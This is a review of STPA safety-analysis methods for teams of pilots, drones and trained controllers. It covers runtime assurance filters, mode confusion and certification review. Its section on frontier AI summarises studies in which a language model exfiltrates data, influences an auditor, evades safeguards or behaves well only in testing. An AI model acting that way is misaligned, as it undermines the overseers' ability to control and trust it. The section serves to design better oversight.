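Kip Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, starts from the relationships between decision-makers. Where two of them depend on each other, the analyst asks how poor coordination could lead to an unsafe command. To guide her, he describes four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination to check. The elements include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. For the boat search, an analyst might turn these four into questions:

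- Authority: If the pilot and a drone assign the southern area to different aircraft, whose decision counts?
- Communication: When a drone leaves an area, does it report whether it has finished searching?
- Predictability: Does the pilot know what a drone will do if it loses its radio link?
- Common understanding: Do all three use the same boundary between north and south?

Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) distinguish coordination from communication in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*. The pilot could receive every message from the drones and still wrongly believe that one of them was covering the south. The drones could also coordinate without exchanging messages, if each had a fixed area to search and knew that the other did too.

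Kip Johnson applied the method to the integration of drones into military and civil flight operations. He found hazardous scenarios and recommendations that were missing from an official hazard analysis. He also extended CAST in the same way and used it to study a friendly-fire accident involving a Patriot missile during the 2003 Iraq war. He reports that this analysis had advantages over the government's investigations in identifying influences on the accident and recommending changes. These comparisons are encouraging, but he was judging his own method, and in the Patriot case he already knew how the accident had happened.

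Elizabeth Pennington, one of his students at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, used STPA-Coordination on a "loyal wingman", an autonomous aircraft that accompanies a crewed fighter. In *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy* (2024), she argues that the US Department of Defense has made such aircraft a priority but has no method for designing how they should coordinate with human pilots. Her analysis of an air combat mission produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, from which she derived 83 design considerations. She and three colleagues, including Kip Johnson, also published the journal article *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025).

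Pennington built the analysis as a computer model in SysML, a standard language for describing systems, and recorded that the modelling took 54 hours in total. Even if all of that time went to the 290 scenarios and causal factors, each took only about 11 minutes on average, so the total probably leaves out much of the reading and discussion behind the analysis.

Such a model links each hazard, command and scenario, so engineers can trace what a design change affects. Pennington and colleagues also found it easier to revise, but it did not make the thinking easier. They observed that the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the aircraft than the earlier ones.

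*Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) applied the method to a team of autonomous satellites. Analyzing a vertical relationship, between a controller and another above it, yielded 139 design constraints. The number of pairs grows quickly with team size, from three in a team of three to 45 in a team of ten, so an analyst studying a large team would have to decide which pairs of members depend on each other enough to be worth analyzing.

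### STPA-Teaming

Kopeikin's method starts from the commands that members of a team can give. To describe the teams themselves, Kopeikin and colleagues use seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| Types of controller | Two people, a person and a machine, or two machines |
| Hierarchy | One supervises the other, they are peers, or a mixture |
| Intent | Cooperative, adversarial or mixed |
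| Connectivity | Global, local or disconnected |
| Information exchange | They send messages, they only observe each other, or each has to predict what the other will do |
| Roles and responsibilities | Prescribed, dynamic or improvised |
| Origins | The same designers developed them to work together, or they meet for the first time in the field |

These dimensions affect what can go wrong. Two drones from one manufacturer can probably exchange messages in a common format, but drones from different countries sent to the same disaster may have to predict each other's actions from observation alone.

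The method also includes nine "dynamics", which are ways in which controllers interact when they work together:

- Lateral coordination: members deal with each other directly as peers. The two drones might divide the sea between them without asking the pilot.
- Mutually closing control loops: members help each other to control something. A monitoring pilot does this when she calls out the airspeed to the pilot flying.
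- Cognitive alignment: members keep their beliefs about the situation consistent.
- Shared authority: more than one member can control the same thing. The helicopter crew and their airspeed hold mode could both command the pitch of the nose.
- Transfer of authority: one member hands control of something to another.
- Dynamic authority: what each member may control changes during the mission.
- Dynamic hierarchy: a member that was supervising another becomes its peer or its subordinate.
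- Dynamic membership: members join or leave, as when a drone goes home to refuel.
- Dynamic connectivity: links between members appear and disappear.

An ordinary cockpit and the airspace around it already have several of these. Kopeikin and colleagues give ACAS-X, a collision avoidance system, as one example. When two aircraft carry it, their systems coordinate directly while the two crews and the air traffic controllers are also trying to keep the aircraft apart.

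Kopeikin and colleagues sorted 101 interactions from the aerospace literature in this way, from formation flying and drone light shows to a ground station that helps an airline pilot flying alone. In this sample, the systems that had not yet entered service had more of the nine dynamics than those that had. They warn that the sample does not represent all aerospace systems, so it shows only that some designers are planning more complicated teams.

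In a team of people and autonomous aircraft, each controller has to model more than a pilot does in a conventional cockpit. Kopeikin and colleagues represent each controller as having models of the aircraft or other process it controls, its environment, its collaborators and any other controllers. If every member needs a model of every other, a team of three needs six of these models and a team of ten needs 90, any of which can be wrong.

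### Counting the combinations

STPA-Teaming replaces the single unsafe control action with an unsafe combination of control actions. Each combination specifies what each controller does or does not do, and the context that makes the combination hazardous. Kopeikin's 2024 thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, uses these combinations to look for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

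Two controllers with two on-off commands each can produce 2⁴ = 16 combinations of commands. In the boat search, each of the three controllers has two commands, one to search the north and one to search the south. A controller can use neither, either, or both (by alternating between the areas), so there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. In general, *n* controllers with *m* on-off commands each can produce 2ⁿᵐ combinations. Ten aircraft with the same two commands each would have 2²⁰, or more than a million.

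Kopeikin limits this growth with an algorithm based on abstraction, which means leaving out details until they matter. A simple version for the boat search would ignore which aircraft was searching each area and record only whether none, one or several were. The 64 combinations then fall into nine groups, with the number of combinations in each shown here:

| | Nobody searches the south | One aircraft searches the south | Two or three search the south |
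|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody searches the north | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| One aircraft searches the north | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Two or three search the north | 4 | 12 | 16 |

Of the 64 combinations, the 15 in the top row and left-hand column have gaps, meaning that nobody is searching at least one area. Another 40 have no gap but have an overlap in at least one area, which could waste time or bring two aircraft too close together. The remaining nine, in the middle of the table, have exactly one aircraft searching each area.

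The analyst can now make one judgment about a whole group, and a team of ten aircraft would still have only nine groups. But the groups do not show which aircraft are searching. In three of the nine combinations in the middle group, one aircraft covers both areas while the other two do nothing. If the aircraft were short of fuel, this difference would matter, and the analyst would have to examine the individual combinations in the group.

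Analysts must examine timing separately, because a transfer can fail even when both controllers do what they should. If the first drone stops searching the north before the second starts, the area goes unsearched in between. If the second starts before the first has left, the two may come too close. For two controllers with two commands each, Kopeikin and colleagues list eight such orderings of starts and stops.

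A mismatch of authority can exist without a gap or overlap. In *Enabling novel collaborative control paradigms for HMT in eVTOL* (2025), NASA researchers use the term "authority-responsibility mismatch" when one team member has the authority to act but another is responsible for the outcome. Their example is the automatic hover mode proposed for electric aircraft, which would give the pilot the extra work of monitoring the computer.

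### From combinations to causes

After finding an unsafe combination, the analyst looks for reasons the controllers would produce it. She considers each controller's beliefs and decisions, then the nine dynamics, and finally other causes such as lost commands and misleading feedback, which she handles much as in basic STPA.

Suppose a pilot is working with two drones on a search, and the second drone, which was covering the south, goes home to refuel. This changes the team's membership, but the drone's radio link was down when it left, so the pilot's display still shows it in the south. The first drone receives its assignments from the pilot and has no instruction to take over, so nobody is searching the south, even though each aircraft is working as designed. The pilot's mistake closely resembles mode confusion, except that her false belief is about how the team has divided the work.

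Kopeikin applied the full method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Jeremiah Robertson had studied this kind of team with basic STPA in 2019, in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*. He wanted to move away from the focus on component reliability in earlier analyses of autonomous drones. He considered security as well as safety, since an enemy who intercepted the team's images or messages could prepare a counterattack.

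Kopeikin used a procedure designed to reveal problems between controllers, such as a task that each leaves to another, and found causal factors that the earlier analysis had missed. Because both analyses covered the same system, this is the best available evidence that STPA-Teaming adds something to basic STPA. However, as with Thomas's scenario templates, some of the improvement may come from looking a second time rather than from the method. To separate the two effects, someone would have to repeat the analysis with basic STPA as well.

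Brittany Bishop, another of Leveson's students, applied STPA-Teaming to a proposed laser communication link between aircraft. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), she explains that the aircraft must keep a clear line of sight and point their lasers precisely at each other while both are moving. Either aircraft can therefore break the link by doing something that would be harmless if the other knew about it. Bishop identified ways the aircraft could lose the link because of failed components, unsafe decisions by one controller or poor coordination between several. The system was still an early concept, so she could recommend changes before engineers settled its design, but nobody could yet check her scenarios in flight.

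### Watching operators train in Norway

Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied STPA-Coordination to people learning to operate real drones. The researchers work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, whose five-day certification course for its Valkyrie drones consists of a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Students alternate between two roles. The mission operator gives the drones tasks and monitors the results, while the vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries. They manage up to three drones, which have some autonomy, including collision avoidance and precision landing.

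The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. They concentrated on two sessions held on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one session, and the students completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud. The students complied with the syllabus and operating guidelines in both, but the researchers still found several coordination problems.

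One problem was confusion about authority, especially when the operators exchanged roles. They sometimes could not tell whether a colleague was giving an order or speaking as an equal, which contributed to delays in carrying out tasks. The changing hierarchy and authority that Kopeikin describes caused trouble here even with only two roles to exchange.

Alerts for events such as a "new detection" were useful, but they also sometimes overwhelmed operators when several drones were flying, causing them to miss other cues or respond late. Stensrud and colleagues recommend filtering the alerts and putting the important ones first. The designers would then have to decide which alerts are important, and an operator who did not know their rule might take silence to mean that a drone had found nothing.

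The students also had trouble predicting what the drones would do. The automatic fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost its radio link or ran low on battery, but operators were unsure which sensors the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue its task. In cockpit terms, they lacked mode awareness. The researchers suggest showing each task's status and each operator's authority more clearly on the screen, and training students in more varied scenarios.

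Stensrud and colleagues conclude that the constraints and training they derived "directly improved" predictability and clarity of authority, but they report no before-and-after measurements. They also don't report the number of operators or how often each problem occurred. An experienced instructor might have noticed the same problems in the recordings without STPA-Coordination. The study is more convincing as evidence that these problems occur during real operations, even with three drones and students following the rules.

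Its combined use of simulators and live flights is also promising. An analyst can explore a loss scenario safely in a simulator, then watch live sessions to see whether people behave as expected. Stensrud and colleagues caution that simulators do not fully reproduce stress, time pressure or bad weather. A crew that exchanges roles smoothly in the simulator may therefore do so less smoothly outdoors in the wind.

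### Choosing between the methods

The two methods would find many of the same problems, but they suit different teams. STPA-Coordination is probably better when the work depends on conversation, judgment and informal roles, because the analyst can study a relationship without first listing everything its members might do. The analyst can also use it with recordings, as the Norwegians did, or on an accident that has already happened. Its weakness is that its elements are broad. Almost any misunderstanding could count as a lack of common understanding, so the result depends heavily on how well the analyst knows the team.

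STPA-Teaming is more suitable when several controllers can give a small number of well-defined commands to the same process. The analyst can go through the combinations of commands in order and show a reviewer which ones she has considered. But even a thorough search will miss a hazard that involves a command she left out. For a single pilot with a conventional autopilot, basic STPA with a carefully drawn control structure is probably enough.

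Engineers could combine the two methods by using STPA-Coordination to find the relationships on which safety depends most, then searching the combinations of commands within those relationships. In the boat search, they might find that handovers before refuelling were the main concern, and examine the timing of those handovers without studying every other combination in detail.

Either analysis would take little effort compared with developing an aircraft. Pennington's 54 hours are less than a week and a half of full-time work, though the total effort was probably greater. The effort STPA-Teaming requires will depend on how many combinations remain after abstraction, because the analyst has to explain each hazardous one. Acting on the results may well take more work than producing them. Designers who receive 83 design considerations, or 65 recommendations with 64 unanswered questions, have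 to decide which ones justify changing the aircraft, and the number of scenarios does not help them decide.

Field evidence for both methods is scarce, partly because there have been few teams to study. In 2023, Kopeikin and colleagues wrote that none of the team-like aviation concepts they listed had entered service. Their list included single-pilot airliners, drone swarms, and crewed aircraft teamed with uncrewed ones. Analysts used basic STPA on a real flight test as early as 2015. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes its use in the Have Raider project, in which a test pilot school tested a controller that could automatically return an aircraft to formation. The project provides some field evidence for the basic method, but it tested only one manoeuvre, under close supervision.

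Most studies of the two extensions also come from their inventors or the inventors' students and close colleagues. The Norwegian study is an exception, and its five-day course would be a good place to compare the methods. Before the students flew, one group of analysts could use STPA-Coordination and another STPA-Teaming to predict where coordination would break down. Observers who had not seen the predictions could then record what went wrong. A method that missed common breakdowns would need improvement. Predictions that did not come true would be harder to judge, since a dangerous combination might take far more flights to appear than the course allows.

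## Analysing controllers that are trained rather than programmed

Engineers wrote the rules of nearly every autopilot discussed so far, and an analyst can read them. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which are set by a training process rather than written by an engineer. In reinforcement learning, the network controls a simulated aircraft and receives a reward that depends on the result, and the training process adjusts the settings to earn more reward. This takes thousands to millions of simulated interactions, according to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022).

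In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas use a teaching example to show what an analyst loses when a controller is trained rather than programmed. An uncrewed aircraft, modelled on the X-47B carrier drone, is low on fuel but abandons its landing. Its software estimates the crosswind from how much the aircraft is slipping sideways at altitude, and a rule makes it abort at once if the crosswind is too high. The remote operator has a report that the crosswind on the ground is fine, so she expects a landing and does not force one. If she requests another landing, the aircraft will abort again.

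The analyst can explain this because the estimate and the rule are both in the software. If a trained network had flown the approach, she might find no variable for crosswind and no rule about it. The network might respond to some unnamed combination of speed, slip and position. It might also fly quite differently near the ship than far from it, even though nobody had defined two modes, and the display would then have no mode to show. She could not assume the network would behave the same way in conditions missing from its training.

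Testing alone is unlikely to be enough to verify a trained controller. Hobbs and colleagues write that conventional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Their source is a study of driverless cars, so the figure is only a rough guide for aircraft.

Most of STPA applies unchanged to a trained controller, because the losses, hazards and unsafe control actions do not depend on how a controller chooses its commands. Only the loss scenarios do. For these, the analyst can assume that the network might give any command at any time, then ask whether the rest of the system would keep the aircraft safe.

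### The XQ-58A

Ryan Bowers's unit, the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, took this approach with the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. In July 2023 the XQ-58A became the first aircraft in the US military's largest class of drones to be flown by machine learning agents. The agents had learned to fly in simulation through reinforcement learning, and a separate programme had developed the aircraft.

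The team had three kinds of protection. The aircraft's computer clipped the agent's commands to fixed limits and disabled the agent if the aircraft went outside set speeds or altitudes. The agent's developers had trained it to stay within limits and made it disable itself if it exceeded them. The test procedures specified when the remote pilot should disable the agent by hand.

Bowers and Thomas treated the agent as a black box and drew the control structure around it. The flight computer sits between the agent and the control surfaces. The agent requests control, and once the computer grants the request, the agent sends commands for roll rate, throttle and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). The remote pilot can fly the aircraft and turn "autonomy mode" on or off. An autonomy operator, a test conductor and the pilot of a chase aircraft also take part, mostly by voice. An automatic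 transition manoeuvre levels the aircraft and steadies its speed before the remote pilot receives control.

The analysis, which the team did before the flight test, found three main flaws:

- The command limiters checked only the size of each command. They did not check combinations, such as a hard pull during a fast roll, or what the agent had commanded a moment earlier. If they allowed 30 degrees of roll per second in either direction, an agent could alternate between left and right until the aircraft was swinging dangerously, without ever exceeding the limit.
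- The team could not easily change the speeds and altitudes at which the computer disabled the agent. To test this protection, they would have had to fly the aircraft to its real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. Her display showed whether autonomy mode was on, but the agent was not always in control when it was.

The last flaw could clearly lead to mode confusion. A pilot who saw that autonomy mode was on could reasonably believe that the agent was flying. The control structure includes a signal showing whether the agent is in control, but it appears to go to the autonomy operator, so the pilot would have to hear about it by voice.

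Bowers and Thomas recommended adjustable limits, an unambiguous display of the agent's status and a mechanism to block unsafe manoeuvres. These recommendations mostly came too late for the aircraft, because its design was fixed. The team could reduce the risks by adding or changing test procedures, but Bowers and Thomas call that approach heavy-handed and some of the remedies "band-aids". They advise using STPA during design.

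The work took 11 days in three sessions, including training in the method. An experienced test engineer might have noticed the inflexible limits without STPA. The finding about autonomy mode is better evidence for the method, because it came from comparing what the pilot saw with which controller was flying. Assuming that the agent could do anything gives the team no way to judge which of its possible mistakes are likely.

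### Runtime assurance

A limiter that accounts for where the aircraft is heading could catch many commands that a simple clip would miss. Runtime assurance uses this idea: a simpler, checked controller monitors a complex one and overrides it near a safety limit. Some versions switch to a prepared escape manoeuvre, while others, called filters, change the command only as much as safety requires.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that works with a safety margin, *h*. For an aircraft that must stay inside a boundary, *h* could be its distance from the boundary. The filter chooses the command closest to the one the network wanted, provided that

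*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*αh*

where *dh*/*dt* is the rate at which the margin is changing and *α* is a positive constant in this simple version of the rule. If *α* is 0.1 per second, a drone 1,000 metres from the boundary may approach it at up to 100 metres per second, but at 200 metres it may approach at only 20. The rule would bring a drone that can hover to a stop at the boundary. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its margin has to include room to turn.

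Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with this by having the computer repeatedly predict what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn at that moment. The smallest margin along the predicted path becomes *h*. The computer then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command, where *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*)

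*λ* is almost zero far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. Suppose *β* is 0.01 per foot and the limit is a minimum altitude. *λ* is then about 0.007 at 500 feet above the limit and about 0.37 at 100 feet. If the pilot pushes the nose down for 0.5 g at 100 feet and the backup commands 1 g, the aircraft receives a command for about 0.7 g.

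The system was tested in September 2024 with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot tried to break limits on load factor, altitude and position. One test used an artificial floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the kind of adjustable limit that the XQ-58A team lacked. The aircraft stayed between them, but in the load factor test it briefly exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g.

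The proof applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point, with no wind and an idealised delay between command and response. In this model, keeping the commanded load factor within limits also keeps the actual load factor within them. The real aircraft did not respond in quite the same way, which explains the small overshoot. Engineers can allow for this by setting the limits a little inside the dangerous values.

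The tests are good evidence that a filter can restrain a determined human pilot. Singletary and colleagues also designed their filter to supervise neural networks, but it did not supervise one in these flights. A network can send commands faster than a person and in patterns that no test pilot would think to try.

### A neural-network wingman

Hobbs and colleagues used STPA to plan for such a test two years before the VISTA flights. In their hypothetical project, "Have Leash", a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. A filter prevents collisions and keeps the wingman inside the test range. A separate envelope monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board if the aircraft exceeds its limits on, for example, speed or angle of attack. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

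The analysis lists five losses, including injury, damage and failure of the mission, and six hazards:

- H1: The aircraft is too close to another aircraft or the ground.
- H2: The aircraft loses control.
- H3: The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace.
- H4: The aircraft manoeuvres violently enough to hurt the pilot or damage itself.
- H5: The aircraft does not keep its data until engineers can collect it.
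- H6: The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations.

Losing data counts as a hazard because the purpose of a test flight is to collect it. This selection from the tables, slightly reworded, shows how the analysis gets from unsafe control actions to requirements:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | It sends a command that would bring the aircraft too close together. | The training took no account of safety limits. | Penalise such commands in training, or train the network with runtime assurance. |
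| Filter | It corrects an unsafe command too late. | The calculation takes too long. | The filter must finish within part of each computing cycle. |
| Filter | It sends no command when one is needed to keep the aircraft apart. | No safe command exists. | The filter should alert the pilot. |
| Envelope monitor | It does not give the pilot control when the aircraft exceeds a limit. | The monitor has a fault. | A faulty monitor must switch to pilot control by default. |
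| Safety pilot | She takes over while the automation is still flying safely, which ends the test. | She does not know its limits well. | The team must cover the limits in every briefing. |

The table for the network itself lists only four unsafe control actions. Three of them, a missing command, a mistimed command and missing data, could apply to any flight software. Only the fourth, an unsafe command, concerns what the network has learned, and its remedy is better training or an outside constraint. The network has no written beliefs to list, so the analysis has no equivalent of Basnight's table of the tiltrotor computer's beliefs.

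A network trained with the filter switched on might come to depend on the filter's corrections and fly badly if the filter failed. The plan for Have Leash includes tests of networks trained with and without the filter, which would help to show whether this happens.

Some rules are too flexible for the filter to enforce. For example, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the leader's tail when the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Breaking this rule briefly may be harmless, so Hobbs and colleagues use such rules in training and leave enforcement to the safety pilot. They also require the team to tell the safety pilot that the filter does not enforce these rules, since she might otherwise assume it does.

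The requirements vary in quality. Engineers can test whether the filter finishes within its computing cycle, but requiring the monitor to "report the correct status to the pilot" only restates the problem. Many others call for a contingency plan that nobody has written yet. Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress.

### Which controller is flying?

Runtime assurance reduces the danger from a network that nobody fully understands, but it adds controllers, and the pilot has to know which of them is flying. On the wingman, she could be wrong in several ways:

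| What happens | What is true | What the safety pilot may believe |
|---|---|---|
| The filter corrects a series of unsafe commands. | The aircraft is safe only because of the filter. | The network is flying well. |
| The envelope monitor gives her control, but the display does not show it. | She has to fly the aircraft. | The network is still flying. |
| The monitor wrongly reports that it has given her control. | The network is still flying. | She has to fly the aircraft. |
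| Someone turns the filter off, then on again when the aircraft are already too close. | The filter may have no safe command left to give. | The filter will keep the aircraft apart. |

Hobbs and colleagues identified the last three problems. They require the display to check the aircraft's position and warn the crew before someone turns the filter back on. The problem in the top row arises because a filter is meant to make unsafe commands harmless, so a pilot who sees only smooth flying could come to trust a poor network. The design signals to her when the filter is intervening, but she would have to notice how often the signal appeared.

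Even the word "engaged" could easily mislead a pilot used to ordinary cockpits, where she does not have to fly when the autopilot is engaged. In the wingman analysis, the envelope monitor is "engaged" when it has given control to the pilot, so she has to fly.

Blending avoids the abrupt changes that Singletary and colleagues did not want their pilot to feel, but a smooth transition is also harder to notice. The helicopter crew whose airspeed hold opposed their stick inputs had a similar problem. A display of *λ* would show the pilot how much control she had left.

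The states of the filter, monitor and switch are programmed, unlike any modes the network may have learned. Engineers can list these programmed states, display them and use a model checker to search for sequences that leave the pilot with a false belief. For the wingman, they could search for every way the monitor could hand over control while the pilot believed the network still had it.

### An automated pilot that failed silently

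In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues studied how people work with an automated pilot protected by such a filter. The 28 participants, whose average age was 23, played an intelligence analyst on a surveillance aircraft and classified ships along a coast while the automated pilot flew. Enemy ships damaged the aircraft if it came within their range.

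In the simpler version, the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to steer it around danger by setting new waypoints. In the other version, the pilot planned its own route around the enemy ships, and a filter kept it out of their range. Each participant's workload depended on the number of ships.

With few ships, the aircraft took hardly any damage in either version. With many ships, it took less damage when the automated pilot avoided them, but missions took longer and participants seemed to know less about what was happening. Under the high workload, 19 of 27 participants (70.3 per cent) correctly answered a question about the situation when they were steering around the ships themselves, compared with 12 of 27 (44.4 per cent) when the automated pilot was steering.

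The difference may be partly due to harder questions in the more complex version. One example question for the simpler version was how many red targets had appeared, while the example for the more complex version was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships. Eye-tracking showed no significant change in how much people looked at the control station, so if they did lose awareness, it was probably not because they looked at the station less.

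The silent failures are more convincing evidence of danger. When many ships were close together, the filter sometimes could not find a command that avoided them all. It gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on towards the enemy. Participants who did not change the route took damage. Hobbs and colleagues had written a requirement that the filter alert the pilot when it cannot find a safe command. An STPA of the simulator might have found the missing alert before participants encountered the problem.

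Participants who experienced a failure said they trusted the automated pilot less afterwards, unlike most of the Dutch airline pilots who described a surprise. In presenting the study, Agbeyibor (2024) concluded that the automated pilot's authority should depend on how sensitive the mission is. Although the automated pilot was not a trained network, a network behind the same filter could create the same problem. The participants were not pilots, and a professional crew might have watched the route more closely.

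Trust may develop differently over months of real flying. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) looks back at Canadian flight tests of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board, and traces how trust changed among the people involved. Engineers designed the tests to develop and demonstrate autonomous flight, not as a controlled experiment on trust.

### STPA of general AI models

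Treating a network as a black box and analysing what surrounds it also works outside aviation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical AI company that uses a large language model, a network trained mainly on text, to write code and run experiments. The company does not know whether it can trust the model, so it adds safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to get around them.

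Mylius took this arrangement from an existing outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. His control structure includes the employee who gives the model tasks, software that passes the model's work between the safeguards, other models that check the work for suspicious content, a human auditor, and the "blue team" that can shut everything down. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then worked through one loss (the company's intellectual property) and one hazard (the model sending sensitive data outside the company). He then wrote loss scenarios for four unsafe control actions.

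In the most useful scenario, the blue team detects an attempt to take data but delays the shutdown. The team is under commercial pressure to finish important research, wrongly believes that closer monitoring will be enough, and lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. Evaluating the model alone would not reveal this problem. A company could address it by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown and ensuring that research managers cannot overrule that person.

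Another scenario is as specific as the XQ-58A findings. The software issues a command to clear the model's memory between tasks, but a bug prevents this, and nothing checks whether the command worked. The remedy is a feedback path that confirms the memory has been cleared. In Mylius's other two scenarios, the model influences the auditor or evades the safeguards. These mostly restate the worries that had led researchers to propose such safeguards, though he traces them to particular gaps in the design.

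The hazards would not pass the review that Leveson and Thomas recommend, because there are far more than ten and the four that Mylius prints all name a component, the model. A better hazard would be "Sensitive data is outside the company's control", which would also lead an analyst to consider an employee who leaks the data or a badly configured server.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is plausible, but he compared his results with an outline that was not meant to be exhaustive, and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He recommends that a company assign one or two people to analyze a real system and compare the results with the risks it already knows. This could take modest effort. In a trial at Google that he cites, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that had probably contributed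 to at least four major incidents in the company's services.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues had the broader aim of developing a common way to describe how people could lose control of AI, and a list of prompts to help analysts find causes in their own systems. Their control structure is a single loop in which people supervise a system that contains an AI. They considered the system's operation but not its training, and left out groups of AI agents and AI that helps the supervisors.

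Barrett and colleagues went through the control loop and listed what could go wrong with the supervisors' decisions, the supervisors' beliefs about the AI, the AI itself, and the commands and feedback between them. Many entries restate familiar concerns in STPA's terms, such as that the AI may have goals its designers did not intend, behave well only during testing, or develop faster than regulation. The hazard in every row of the general table is "System safety constraint X not met", so an engineer has to supply the constraint, the context and the remedy. The entries may still be useful as reminders, which is how Barrett and colleagues intend analysts to use them.

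In the worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag bomb threats, and human supervisors check samples of its work. The agent learns patterns that indicate a threat better than the agency's chosen keywords do. When the supervisors find unflagged messages that contain the keywords, they conclude that the agent is making mistakes and force it to use the keywords, which makes it more likely to miss a bomb threat. The V-22 pilots at New River made a similar mistake when they kept pressing the reset button. An engineer could guard against harmful corrections by testing each one on past cases with known outcomes before applying it.

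The example also gives a reason to doubt the supervisors' sampling. If the agent misses a threat in one of every 100,000 unflagged conversations, supervisors who check 1,000 of these at random have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding a missed threat, so they would learn almost nothing from finding none. In Barrett and colleagues' control structure, supervisors also get feedback by learning of threats from elsewhere and checking whether the agent flagged them. For threats this rare, that comparison would probably be much more informative than the samples.

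## Judging an analysis and using it in certification

A regulator who receives an STPA with an application for a new aircraft will rarely have time to repeat the analysis, so she has to judge it from the documents and from what she knows about the people who wrote them.

### What a reviewer can check

Analysts number each loss, hazard, unsafe control action, scenario and requirement, and link each item to the one it came from. A reviewer can then trace any requirement back to the loss it should prevent. At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, Harkleroad, Vela and Kuchar (2013) examined these links in an analysis by Leveson's group of new tools for spacing aircraft. Their *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Method and Results* found the early steps clear and repeatable, but the requirements did not always follow from them. One requirement set a precise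 accuracy for the signals that aircraft use to report their positions, and the reviewers could not tell where the figures came from. The analysts had taken another requirement from the documents for a collision avoidance system. Both requirements may be sensible, but an engineer who later wanted to relax one would not know which danger that might reintroduce.

To check coverage, the reviewer compares the commands in the control structure with the rows in the tables. She should also ask which entries the analysts deleted. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* (2024), McCafferty and Bumgardner analyzed a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320. They deleted an entry in which the operator gave control to the automatic guidance system without first switching it on, because it would have required earlier mistakes in the start-up, the handover and the crew's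 communication. Excluding entries that depend on a chain of errors keeps the tables short, but it is risky in a study of mode confusion because one false belief can cause several mistakes in a row, as it did in Basnight's go-around scenario.

In the same project, an indicator at the ground station showed the crew that the guidance system was healthy and ready to take control, but not whether it had taken control. The XQ-58A team had found a similar gap in their remote pilot's display. A reviewer can check the feedback in any design for this gap by asking whether each display shows what a controller is doing or only what it is able to do.

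None of these checks will reveal a scenario that nobody thought of. Harkleroad and colleagues noticed that the analysis had missed one such scenario, in which the new speed advice covers other information on an air traffic controller's screen. The analysis did require that the tools not interfere with existing systems, but this was probably too general to lead a designer to the problem. Someone who had worked at such a screen would have been more likely to think of it.

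The reviewer therefore also needs to know who did the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a team with expertise in all the relevant fields, led by a qualified STPA facilitator who has usually spent years leading large projects. The facilitator answers questions about the method and checks the results for gaps. Thomas and Van Houdt warn that people can be familiar with STPA for years without becoming experts in it.

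This is reasonable advice, but it makes the method hard to fault, because its supporters can always blame a poor result on the facilitator. Harkleroad and colleagues come close to doing this when they suggest that people who report little benefit from STPA may lack the skill to use it, though they had seen beginners get incomplete results by applying the method superficially. A regulator would need an agreed standard for facilitators, and in 2024 the FAA did not have specific enough criteria to judge whether an applicant's staff were qualified.

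### Regulators try the method

Thomas and Van Houdt's advice comes from an FAA-funded project in which regulators tried STPA themselves. About 20 FAA specialists took part, with others from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Brazil's civil aviation agency, NASA and the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). More than 80 per cent of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

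The evaluation began with a list of problems with current regulation, and early participants wrote the questions the group would use to judge STPA. After a short course, the participants applied STPA to aircraft systems that had already been through the standard approval process. Another team collected reports of problems with these systems in service. The participants saw the reports only after they had finished their analyses, and then compared them with their own results and the original safety assessments.

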